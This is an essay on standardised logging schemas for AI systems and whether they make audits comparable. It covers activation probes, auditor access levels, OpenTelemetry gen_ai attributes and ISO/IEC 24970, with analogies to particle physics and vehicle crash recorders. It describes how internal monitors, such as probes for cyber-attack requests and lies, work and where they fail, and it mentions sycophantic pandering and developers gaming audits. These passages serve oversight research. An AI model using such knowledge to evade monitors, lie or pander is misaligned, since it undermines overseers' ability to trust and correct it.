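# Standardised logging schemas for the internals of AI systems, and whether they make audits comparable

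## What is recorded inside an AI system and what an audit compares

A logging schema specifies which fields a stored record has, what each field is called, what type of value it holds and whether it is compulsory. Aircraft flight recorders and hospital computer systems use such schemas for their logs. A standardised schema for the internals of AI systems would apply the same approach to the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. The hope is that an auditor could then directly compare records from two developers' systems.

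In a hypothetical case, two developers each run a chatbot, and each has built a monitor that works on the model's internals rather than its text. Both report that the monitor fired on 1.6% of a sample of conversations, and an auditor must decide whether the two systems are alike in this respect. The matching figures are not enough, even if both developers entered them in a field with the same name. The auditor does not yet know whether the monitors detect the same thing, measure at comparable places in the model, use equally strict thresholds or ran on similar conversations. To settle the matter, the auditor also needs each monitor's error rates on known cases.

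### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in small pieces called tokens (a word, or part of one). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model is several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the vector x of one token:

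x → x + (attention update) → x + (attention update) + (MLP update)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory because layers add to it without overwriting it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

The attention update moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and uses them to mix in information from those positions. The table of weights is an attention pattern, and a layer typically computes many in parallel, one for each "attention head". Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". At the repeated "Aunt", certain heads place a large weight on "Sally", which makes "Sally" a likely next word. The MLP update uses a small network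 inside the layer, called a "multilayer perceptron", to process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses them to choose the next token.

An activation is any intermediate number or array of numbers that the network computes while processing an input, such as a residual stream vector or an attention pattern. Unlike activations, the model's weights stay the same for every input after training.

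Recording an activation requires a way to identify where it comes from. Interpretability researchers usually use hook points, which are named places in the computation where a tool can read or change the values passing through. *The Hook System*, part of the documentation for the open-source library TransformerLens, describes hook points as modules that pass their input on unchanged unless a researcher has attached a function that copies or edits it. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` refers to the residual stream after block 5, where each block is one layer and the count starts at zero.

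The monitor in the invented case has real counterparts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the monitoring of user-facing versions of Gemini for attempts at cyber-attack. Their tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The simplest version takes the vectors x₁ to xₙ of a text's n tokens at one layer near the middle of the model, and computes

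score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the alarm goes off. So "1.6%" would be the share of sampled conversations with a score above τ. The developer chose the layer, the training examples behind w and b, the averaging over tokens, the threshold and the sample. A change to any of these can move the percentage while the chatbot itself stays exactly as it was.

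### Four kinds of record

Activations are only part of what a developer might log, and comparing the other kinds of record works quite differently.

- Activations: the raw arrays, such as the residual stream at one hook point for every token of a conversation.
- Readouts: results that someone derives from activations, such as a probe score or a written description of what a set of activations represents. The 1.6% is a summary of readouts.
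- Decisions and actions: what the system did. It refused a request, called a software tool, approved a payment.
- Development history: how the system came to be, including training runs, datasets, test results and the names of the people who approved a release.

Schemas for recording decisions already exist. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys formats for clinical systems, connected devices, data lineage and other uses. It describes the OPA Decision Log as the only open-source format that has an explicit schema, is designed for policy decisions and is in active use at production scale. For development history, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a short set of core fields for every event, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model and the dataset. Regulators or industries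 could add compulsory fields.

Some records, such as those of tool calls, have a structure that does not depend on the model. Each tool call has a tool, arguments and a time. The meaning of an activation vector's entries does depend on the model, so entry 212 in one model need not correspond to entry 212, or to any single entry, in another. Readouts fall between the two. A probe score is one number with a name that people understand, such as "deception", but its meaning depends on the underlying activations and on how the developer built the probe.

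### Logs, audits and access

A log is a stored record of events or measurements made while a system is trained or run, and a schema gives different logs a common format. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models that manage computer networks, argues that without shared formats for tool calls, approvals and audit logs, every system remains a one-off and results are hard to compare. It also describes a single universal standard as unlikely in the near term.

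*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper lists comparison across companies among the expected benefits. An auditor who works with several developers can spot patterns that no single developer would see, whereas without shared assessment, safety practices "remain difficult to compare across organizations".

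How much an auditor can compare depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system's weights, activations and gradients (which measure how sensitive a result is to small changes), and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, roughly what a log of development history would hold.

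### Three levels of comparability

"Comparable" can mean at least three things, and a schema helps with them to very different degrees.

Records are comparable in form when they have the same fields. Suppose two developers fill in a schema with the fields `monitor`, `layer`, `threshold` and `share_flagged`, and both enter "deception", 20, 0.5 and 1.6%. A program can read both files, line up the columns and reject an entry of the wrong type. Software can check only this level of comparability from the schema alone.

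They are comparable in quantity when the fields hold the same measured quantity. The two developers may fail to meet this condition without knowing it. For example, the first might average over tokens, as in the formula above, while the second takes the highest-scoring token. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that take the maximum, because an average can hide a few harmful lines in a very long text. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens, and the probe's value before squeezing is −2 for 98 of them and +6 for the other two (again invented numbers). The average is −1.84, which gives a score of about 0.14 and no alarm. The maximum is 6, which gives a score above 0.99 and an alarm. Both scores would be logged in the same field, with the same type and threshold. A more detailed schema could have caught this particular mismatch by requiring a field for the aggregation method, if its designers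 had thought of it.

Records are comparable in finding when the same value supports the same conclusion about both systems. This can fail even if both records measure the same quantity. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the same model and thresholds, those monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection filtered in the same way. Two developers might therefore report 1% and 3% for identical systems, or both report 1.6% for rather different ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly concludes from four case studies of monitors that the claim a score supports depends on its target, the unit it applies to, what it is compared with and the evidence for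 its calibration.

### Why auditors want internals at all

An audit can avoid the difficulty of comparing internals by testing only behaviour. Two chatbots both produce text, so an auditor can put the same questions to each without a shared vocabulary for their internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts this independence from the model's inner workings among the advantages of black-box audits. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

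Casper and colleagues made the now-standard argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box testing can find failures but can hardly rule them out. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain itself is a poor substitute for inspecting its internals, because its explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

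They illustrate what internals add with the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Without access to internals, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander in this way, which is stronger evidence than many transcripts without signs of pandering. A successful classifier would be much weaker evidence that the model does pander because, as Sawant and Krejčí point out, a probe that finds information in an activation does not show how the model uses it.

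*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists the residual stream and attention heads among the things an outside evaluator should be able to inspect. Brundage and colleagues included depth of access in a scale of four assurance levels. Access at the lowest level is mainly through a black-box interface, while the third level and above include white-box access to all models, which they did not yet consider feasible in January 2026. In practice, external evaluators often get only black-box access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Developers do examine internals themselves. For example, Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during training.

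Until recently, researchers had done little to measure how much an auditor gains from examining a system more deeply. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit and varied how many layers the auditor could see, how many queries they could make and how large a probe they could train. They scored two of the audits by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

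Internals barely mattered in fairness audits that estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, as one would expect, because the gap is a property of the outputs. They mattered more when the developer might be cheating by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. With only the final prediction, the probe's score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the amount of data. The score improved as more of the model was revealed, and the layer closest to the input, which was revealed last, still added 0.05. These audits used small classifiers with five input values, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large models.

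The lie-detection audit used four large language models, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A hundred transcripts with that one layer gave a higher AUROC (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without it (0.90). This suggests that a logging schema can provide most of the benefit of recording every layer by recording one well-chosen layer. In the manipulation audit, however, the layer nearest the input was also useful, and in the lie-detection audit, results for one model, Mistral, kept improving with deeper layers. A schema that required only one specific layer would therefore suit only some audits and models.

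The probes in the same experiment were trained on lies that models told under instruction. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on new examples of such lies but only 0.67 on lies that arose in other ways. A log field called "lie score" would not show this difference.

### From the 2020 proposal to the present standard

The idea that AI developers should keep standardised records predates most of this research. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps taken in problem definition, design, development and operation, so nobody could hold developers to their later claims. They proposed audit trails, which they defined as traceable logs of steps in a system's operation and potentially also in its design and testing. They cited flight data recorders as a precedent, and IEC 61508, a safety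 standard used in nuclear power among other industries, as an example of a standard that specifies the required trails. Nothing similar was yet established for AI. They recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses, and make the resulting standards free to read.

The material in question was code changes, logs of training runs and model outputs, which are development history and decisions in the terms used above. A separate recommendation in the report covers research into the inner workings of models, but it does not propose a common record of activations.

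Six years later, the standards bodies have delivered much of what the 2020 report asked for on logging events. The international organisations ISO and IEC have drafted standard 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and the cover gives the voting period as 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached the final-draft stage and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment, with neither finalised. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, says the international standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The European draft does refer to "internal factors", but the examples given by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, are sensor values, performance and data.

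As far as public sources show, no standards body has adopted a schema for logging activations across developers, and none of the drafts just described is meant to provide one. The existing conventions belong to individual research tools, and even those change. TransformerLens now has two naming systems. The residual stream after block 5 is `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in the older one and `blocks.5.hook_out` in the newer.

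## Why shared formats work for physical event data

The 2020 proposal for AI audit trails cited flight data recorders as a precedent. Airlines, carmakers and particle physicists store measurements from very different machines in common formats, and investigators can compare the results. Their schemas look much like one that someone might draft for activations, but the fields refer to a different kind of thing.

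### Particle physics

In a particle collider, two beams meet inside a detector, which records what comes out. Physicists call each recorded collision an event and the schema for storing it an event data model. EDM4hep is the event data model of Key4hep, a shared software collection for future colliders. *The Stack* (Carceller, 2026), a set of slides from CERN, lists seven participating projects, including CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC). Key4hep's programs exchange data through EDM4hep, which *EDM4hep* (2025) describes as their "common language".

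The schema is a text file in which each line defines one field with a type, a name, a comment and usually a unit. A tool called PODIO generates C++ code from this file (*Towards podio v1.0*, 2023). Programs use that code to read and write data, so everyone using the same version of the file gets the same fields and types. PODIO's manual, *Data Models and Data Model Definitions*, explains why the schema includes units: "For describing physics quantities it is important to know their units."

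One of the data types is called `ReconstructedParticle`. A copy of the definition in the code browser of the EIC, a collider planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, has these fields:

| Field | Type | Unit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PDG` | integer | none | kind of particle, in a standard numbering (11 is an electron) |
| `energy` | number | GeV | energy |
| `momentum` | 3 numbers | GeV | momentum in each direction |
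| `referencePoint` | 3 numbers | mm | where the detector measured the particle |
| `charge` | number | e | electric charge, in multiples of the proton's |
| `mass` | number | GeV | mass |
| `goodnessOfPID` | number | none | confidence in the identification, from 0 to 1 |
| `covMatrix` | 10 numbers | GeV² | uncertainties of energy and momentum, and how they are related |

A gigaelectronvolt (GeV) is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass and momentum. Each particle's entry links to the detector signals behind it, so a physicist who doubts the entry can trace it back to those signals.

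### From raw signals to particles

No detector measures a `ReconstructedParticle` directly. For example, the calorimeter, the part of a detector that measures energy, consists of many cells that absorb particles and give off a signal. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the size of the signal into a whole number of "ADC counts".

EDM4hep also has a type for this stage, `RawCalorimeterHit`, which contains a cell number, an amplitude in ADC counts and a time stamp. However, the cell number is defined as "detector specific", and the energy behind one count depends on the detector's materials and electronics. Raw hits from two detectors therefore have the same format, but their cell numbers and amplitudes are not comparable.

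Calibration turns the counts into energy. In the simplest case,

energy = gain × (counts − pedestal)

where the pedestal is the reading of an empty cell and the gain is the energy per count. Suppose detector A has a gain of 0.02 GeV and a pedestal of 50, while detector B has a gain of 0.005 GeV and a pedestal of 200 (invented numbers). Then 1,050 counts in A and 4,200 counts in B both mean 20 GeV. The result goes into another type, `CalorimeterHit`, which has an energy in GeV with its error, a time in nanoseconds and a position in millimetres.

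Physicists can find the gain by firing a test beam of particles with known energy at the calorimeter. Once the detector is running, they can also use the Z boson, a particle with a mass of about 91.2 GeV that sometimes decays into an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. If the calorimeter reads both energies 1% too high, the mass physicists calculate from the pair is also 1% too high, and they can correct the gain. The Z has the same mass in every detector, so separate teams can calibrate against the same reference.

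Reconstruction then works out which particles caused the signals. Software groups neighbouring calorimeter hits into clusters. Another part of the detector, the tracker, records points along the path of each charged particle, and the software fits a curve through them. A magnetic field bends the path, and for a particle with one unit of charge, the momentum at right angles to the field is approximately

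p = 0.3 × B × R

with p in GeV, the field B in tesla and the radius R of the curve in metres. In a 2-tesla field, a particle with a momentum of 6 GeV follows a curve with a radius of 10 metres. In a 4-tesla field the radius is 5 metres. The two trackers record quite different patterns of points, but both tracks give 6 GeV. Finally, the software combines tracks and clusters into particles.

Energies and momenta in event data carry over well between experiments. *LEP Data@EDM4hep* (2026) discusses converting data from LEP, a CERN collider that shut down in 2000, into the shared format EDM4hep. Physicists could then analyse the old data with tools built for the proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC). EDM4hep did not exist when the LEP data were recorded, but this matters little because the unit of energy, the GeV, has not changed its meaning since.

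Other fields carry over less well. EDM4hep's `ParticleID` type stores a hypothesis about what a particle is and a likelihood "in a user defined normalization". Two experiments can fill in this field correctly and still use different scales, just as two AI developers could with a probe score. It is also uncertain that one data model will suit every experiment. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) calls this an underlying assumption that EDM4hep appears to meet, and leaves a more definitive assessment until after further studies of the planned hadron collider.

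### Flight and car recorders

In aircraft and cars, most of the conversion from raw signal to physical quantity happens before an investigator sees the data. Regulators specify the result and leave the choice of sensor largely to the manufacturer.

*Appendix M to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets out the specification for US airliners in a table, with one row per parameter and columns for range, accuracy, sampling interval and resolution. The limits apply even while a parameter is changing at its maximum rate, and all data must line up in time to within one second.

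The rules for cars come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A car's event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the regulation known as 49 CFR Part 563, does not oblige carmakers to install one, but any recorder they do install in a light vehicle must record 15 elements:

- the change in forward velocity during the crash, its maximum and the time of the maximum
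- speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, all before the crash
- how often the recorder had been switched on, both at the crash and at download
- whether the driver wore a belt and whether the airbag warning lamp was lit
- when the front airbags deployed, for the driver and for the passenger
- the number of impacts, the time between them and whether the recording is complete

The table below gives one full row from each set of rules. The aircraft row follows CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 121*, a copy of a related flight recorder specification. The car row combines the 2023 format requirements with the sampling requirements in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026).

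| | Aircraft: vertical acceleration | Car: indicated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −3 g to +6 g | 0 to 200 km/h |
| Accuracy | ±1% of the maximum range, leaving aside a zero-point error of ±5% | ±1 km/h |
| Sampling | 8 times per second | 10 times per second, for the 20 seconds before the crash |
| Resolution | 0.01 g | 1 km/h |

Resolution is the smallest difference that a record can show, and a schema could specify it for any number. Accuracy is how close the recorded number is to the true value, so a schema can specify it only for quantities that have a true value, such as an aircraft's acceleration.

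Much of Part 563 consists of definitions that make data from different carmakers comparable. Carmakers cannot record the same "twenty seconds before the crash" unless they agree when a crash begins, so the rule defines a time zero. For continuously running systems, it normally depends on a change in velocity of more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds. The rule also defines lateral acceleration as positive from the driver's left to right, and vertical acceleration as positive downwards. If an engineer assumed the opposite, the file would still be valid, but the signs of these values would be reversed.

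Even so, the rule leaves some gaps. "Indicated" speed is the reading of whichever subsystem the carmaker designates. If that subsystem counts wheel rotations, the reading can be too low when the wheels lock in a skid. Carmakers need to report acceleration only if they record it, and they may choose its range, accuracy and resolution. Investigators can cope with these gaps because they have other evidence, such as skid marks and damage to the car.

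NHTSA also requires the recorder to store most of the required elements in the specified format during standard crash tests, and the data to remain retrievable for at least 10 days. The test laboratory measures the car with its own instruments, so it can check whether the recorded data are accurate.

### Four conditions, applied to a model's internals

These formats have at least four things in common:

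1. **The quantity exists independently of the recorder.** A car has a speed whether or not anyone logs it, and a police radar can measure the same speed.
2. **It has units.** Two carmakers who both write 60 km/h mean the same speed.
3. **There is a reference for calibration.** Examples are a test beam, the mass of the Z or a crash laboratory's instruments.
4. **The list of quantities changes slowly.** The 15 required elements are the same in the 2023 edition of Part 563 and in the 2026 rule.

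The next table applies them to two kinds of internal record, a residual stream vector and a probe score.

| Condition | Residual stream vector | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Exists independently of the recorder | **Holds in part.** The model computes the vector whether or not anyone logs it, and two tools that read the same hook point get the same numbers. But entry 212 need not have a counterpart in another model. | **Holds in part.** The score exists only once someone has built the probe. What it is meant to detect, such as a request for help with a cyber-attack, can often be established without it. |
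| Has units | **Fails.** The entries are bare numbers on a scale that results from training. | **Holds in part.** A score of 0.7 has no unit, and may or may not mean a 70% chance. A false alarm rate per 1,000 messages is a countable quantity, though it depends on the messages. |
| Has a reference for calibration | **Fails.** There is no standard input for which anyone knows the correct vector. Running the model again can confirm only that the log copied the numbers properly. | **Holds in part.** Labelled examples can serve as a reference, but examples of one kind, such as lies told under instruction, may not represent others. |
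| Comes from a list that changes slowly | **Holds in part.** Transformers have had a residual stream, attention and MLPs for years. Details vary between models, and tools rename their hook points. | **Fails so far.** Each developer decides which properties to monitor and how, and methods change quickly. |

None of the entries is a plain "holds". The residual stream does worst on units and calibration, which make values in GeV or km/h comparable across instruments. Some other activations do slightly better. For example, attention weights are proportions that add up to 1 for each token, so their scale is the same in every model that uses standard attention, although this doesn't mean that heads in two models have the same role.

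A raw activation is in some ways like an ADC count. Both are numbers from a particular channel of a particular device, on a scale set by how the device was built. A physicist can convert the count into GeV because it reflects the energy a particle deposited in the cell, which any other detector could have measured. Nobody knows of a similar common quantity behind each entry of a residual stream vector, and developers can permute or rotate the entries without changing what the model does. The closest counterpart to a reconstructed particle is probably a calibrated readout, such as a probe score with known error rates. The table suggests that a shared format is also more likely to work for such readouts, although it would need an agreed list of properties and agreed test cases.

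### Formats that took years to settle

A supporter of a schema for activations could reply that I am comparing a young field with finished standards, and that the older formats were also messy, negotiated and open to revision.

The rules for car crash recorders are a good example. Carmakers were already installing these recorders voluntarily when NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set uniform requirements, which first applied to cars built from September 2012. Recorders had to log speed twice per second for the 5 seconds before a crash, or about 10 readings.

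In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to study whether recording 5 seconds of data was enough. The study, published in 2022, found that 5 seconds often missed critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and crashes where a car left the road. In December 2024 NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds at 10 samples per second. Industry groups and a carmaker petitioned against the timetable, arguing that recorders would need more memory, and more backup power to save the data if a crash cut the electricity. A safety group, Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, replied that the change mostly needed minor software updates and a little memory. In May 2026 NHTSA sided largely with the industry on timing. Now 25% of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, almost sixteen years after Congress ordered the study. Small manufacturers get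 longer.

Aviation has also revised its list of parameters. In February 1995, US accident investigators asked for Boeing 737s to record more parameters, and a later rule by the FAA, the aviation regulator, extended the requirements to everything that recorders could collect cost-effectively. Car rules still lag behind the technology. Some carmakers record the status of driver-assistance systems, which NHTSA says Part 563 does not require.

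EDM4hep was unsettled until recently. The FCC project had its own data model before it adopted the common one, and its guide describes the switch as time-intensive. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of edm4hep* warns that the 2024 pre-release almost certainly cannot read files from earlier versions. In January 2024 the developers switched the momentum of simulated particles to a more precise number type. They reversed the change two weeks later because every momentum came out as zero without a way to convert between schema versions. Some fields, including particle charge, had no unit until April 2025. Version 1.0 is now out, and Carceller reports that it is backwards compatible because PODIO can handle changes between schema versions.

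Activations are currently named inconsistently, but this is weak evidence against a future standard because people can create references where none existed. Early thermometers gave inconsistent readings until their makers adopted common fixed points, such as the melting point of ice. Shared sets of labelled test cases might similarly make probe scores comparable.

The reply is less convincing for raw activations. The revisions to the car rules changed how long and how often a recorder samples speed, and those to EDM4hep mostly changed names, number types and links between records. Speed and momentum already had units and references before anyone drafted either format. A committee could also settle the names, types and sampling of activations, but it could not specify an accuracy for entry 212, because there is no true value outside the model for it to match.

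## Existing schemas for logging decisions and actions

Unlike an activation, a tool call goes to another program, which can keep its own record of it. Engineers have therefore made more progress on common formats for logging what AI systems do than for logging what they compute internally, although even the formats for actions are unfinished.

### One agent step in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains shared formats for telemetry, the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields called attributes. The project's semantic conventions fix the names and meanings of these attributes. One group covers generative AI, and most of its attribute names begin with `gen_ai`.

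An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can request tools and continue with their results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* illustrates the message format with an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests a tool called `get_weather`, the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model writes a reply. The table below shows how a log might record this step. Most values come from OpenTelemetry's examples, but the agent's name is invented.

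| Stage | Where it goes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | span with the operation `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`: Weather Helper; `gen_ai.agent.version`: 1.0.0 |
| Prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | a part of type `text`: "Weather in Paris?" |
| First model call | span with the operation `chat` | `gen_ai.provider.name`: openai; `gen_ai.request.model`: gpt-4; `gen_ai.request.temperature`: 0.0; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 100 |
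| Reasoning text | no attribute of its own | any such text would have to go inside the messages |
| Tool request | `gen_ai.output.messages` | a part of type `tool_call`, with an `id`, the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris" |
| Tool runs | span with the operation `execute_tool` | the execution itself |
| Result | `gen_ai.input.messages` of the second model call | a part of type `tool_call_response`, with the same `id` and "rainy, 57°F" |
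| Reply | `gen_ai.output.messages` of the second model call | a part of type `text`, and the finish reason `stop` |

The attributes in the first row come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The shared `id` lets an auditor match a request with its result even if the agent made several calls at once.

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions lists 28 attributes for a model call. Only two are always required, `gen_ai.operation.name` and `gen_ai.provider.name`. Seven more are required under some condition, for example if the call ended in an error, and 15 are recommended. The other four are opt-in, and an auditor would probably want these most: the input messages, the output messages, the system instructions (standing instructions that the model receives separately from the chat) and the definitions of the available tools. OpenTelemetry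 warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a good reason not to record them by default. But because these attributes are opt-in, two developers can both follow the conventions while one keeps every conversation and the other keeps little more than a list of calls.

Auditors also need to be careful when comparing some attributes. For example, `gen_ai.provider.name` records the provider that the logging software detects. Customers can use several companies' models through OpenAI's interface format, so a record marked `openai` may refer to another company's model. The model name and server address can help identify the system.

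Token counts can be hard to compare. `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include tokens that the provider read from a cache because it had processed the same text before. Suppose 800 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens are cached. One provider might report a total of 1,000, while another might report 200 new tokens and 800 cached ones, which the logging software has to add together. If it doesn't, the attribute holds 1,000 for the first provider and 200 for the second. Even correct counts for the same prompt can differ, because models divide text into tokens differently.

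None of the 28 attributes records an internal state of the model. The closest attribute in the conventions may be `gen_ai.embeddings.dimension.count`, which applies to models that turn text into a vector and return it to the customer. It records the vector's length but not its entries.

The omission makes sense because the span for a model call describes the call from the client's side, where the logging software usually runs. A client that uses another company's model can log only what it sent and received, which is roughly what an auditor with black-box access could see. A company that runs its own model could add private attributes for activations or probe scores, but it would have to make up the names.

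### Names that are still changing

OpenTelemetry marks every `gen_ai` attribute in these tables as "Development". The only stable attributes are the error type, server address and server port, which also apply to other software.

The best-known change came in version 1.37, which renamed the provider attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to an overview of the releases by the database company Greptime (2026). The same version changed how logs store conversations. Tools had previously recorded a separate event for each message, so long conversations produced many small events that engineers found hard to query. Tools now record the messages together on the span or in one event, so converting an old record takes more than renaming a field.

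Later versions mostly added to the schema. Version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, which might be suitable for recording probe scores, although recording them in a shared place would not establish what the probes measure. Version 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models with tools. Version 1.40 added document retrieval and a guide to calculating input tokens for Anthropic's models, and version 1.41 added counts of reasoning tokens.

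OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* recommends that tools following version 1.36 or older keep doing so by default and offer the latest version through a setting. This keeps companies' existing dashboards working, but it also leaves both old and new field names in use. An auditor who searches only for the new name `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss records that use the old one, probably without seeing an error message.

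In 2026 the conventions moved to a separate repository, and the project no longer maintains the old page, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and explains that the conventions can now change on their own schedule. The new repository already had 123 open issues in late May, according to a directory listing for OpenTelemetry. As of 21 August the repository had no official release, and the conventions were still in development.

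These differences are inconvenient for auditors, but a patient engineer can work around them. `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name` both refer to the provider, so a script can translate one into the other if each record states which version it follows. A script like this could not match up the entries of two models' residual streams.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and Article 12

OpenTelemetry specifies names in detail and has less to offer on which events matter for risk. The international standard on AI logging has the opposite emphasis. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, devotes a whole clause to triggers, the circumstances that cause a system to make a log entry:

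- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of an adversarial attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and drift in the model
- **Human oversight:** interventions by the people in charge, and audits

A further clause separates required from recommended information. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), it covers error codes, messages, severity and impact, and the system's response, such as retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. Entries should also have time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

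Much of this resembles the log of any other large computer system, and it is better for finding faults than bad judgement. If a model approves a fraudulent payment because it misread an invoice, the system doesn't crash and may not record an error code. The auditor then has to rely on the entries for the user's request and its outcome, which contain only as much detail as the developer chose to include.

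Annex A of the draft contains an information model with a data structure for log entries. The annex is "informative", which in ISO's terminology means that it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so developers can use the structure as it is, adapt it or design their own. According to VDE, the draft does not impose a fixed schema.

The introduction explains this flexibility by saying that developers and other stakeholders "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It adds that an event's relevance can change later, as users' needs and operating conditions change or the system interacts with other AI systems. This is a fair argument against a long compulsory list, and it probably applies even more strongly to internals, where researchers are still working out which measurements are informative.

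ISO/IEC would have developers choose which events to log according to risk, so two conforming logs can cover different events. For example, one hypothetical developer of recruitment software considers drift a serious risk and logs 40 drift alarms in a year, while another doesn't monitor drift and logs none. Someone who compared only the logs might conclude that the second system is more stable.

The draft partly remedies this by requiring the technical documentation to specify the data structures, and to explain and justify the criteria for relevant events and for logging them. An auditor can learn from this documentation why the second log has no drift alarms. But the auditor has to start by comparing the two sets of documents, because matching the logs' columns with a program isn't enough.

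As for internals, the draft lists "status snapshots" among the things a log can include, with "model state" as an example. A developer could log a residual stream vector as model state. But the draft's description of snapshots does not mention layers, hook points or number types, so two developers who both logged "model state" might have recorded entirely different things.

Much of the demand for this standard comes from Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its use. The article comes closest to listing fields for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the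 people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article states the purposes of logging and leaves the details to be worked out elsewhere.

European standards are supposed to supply those details. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to Smith, ISO and IEC develop the technical content, and a European standard connects it to the Act. Here that standard is prEN 18229-1, which refers to 24970.

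Neither document is ready for that role yet. The entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists prEN 18229-1 as not harmonised, and ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft in June. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, now uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but labels the German version a final draft and gives no publication date.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, including those in Article 12. Some now apply from 2 December 2027 and others from 2 August 2028.

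### Three proposals for a common record

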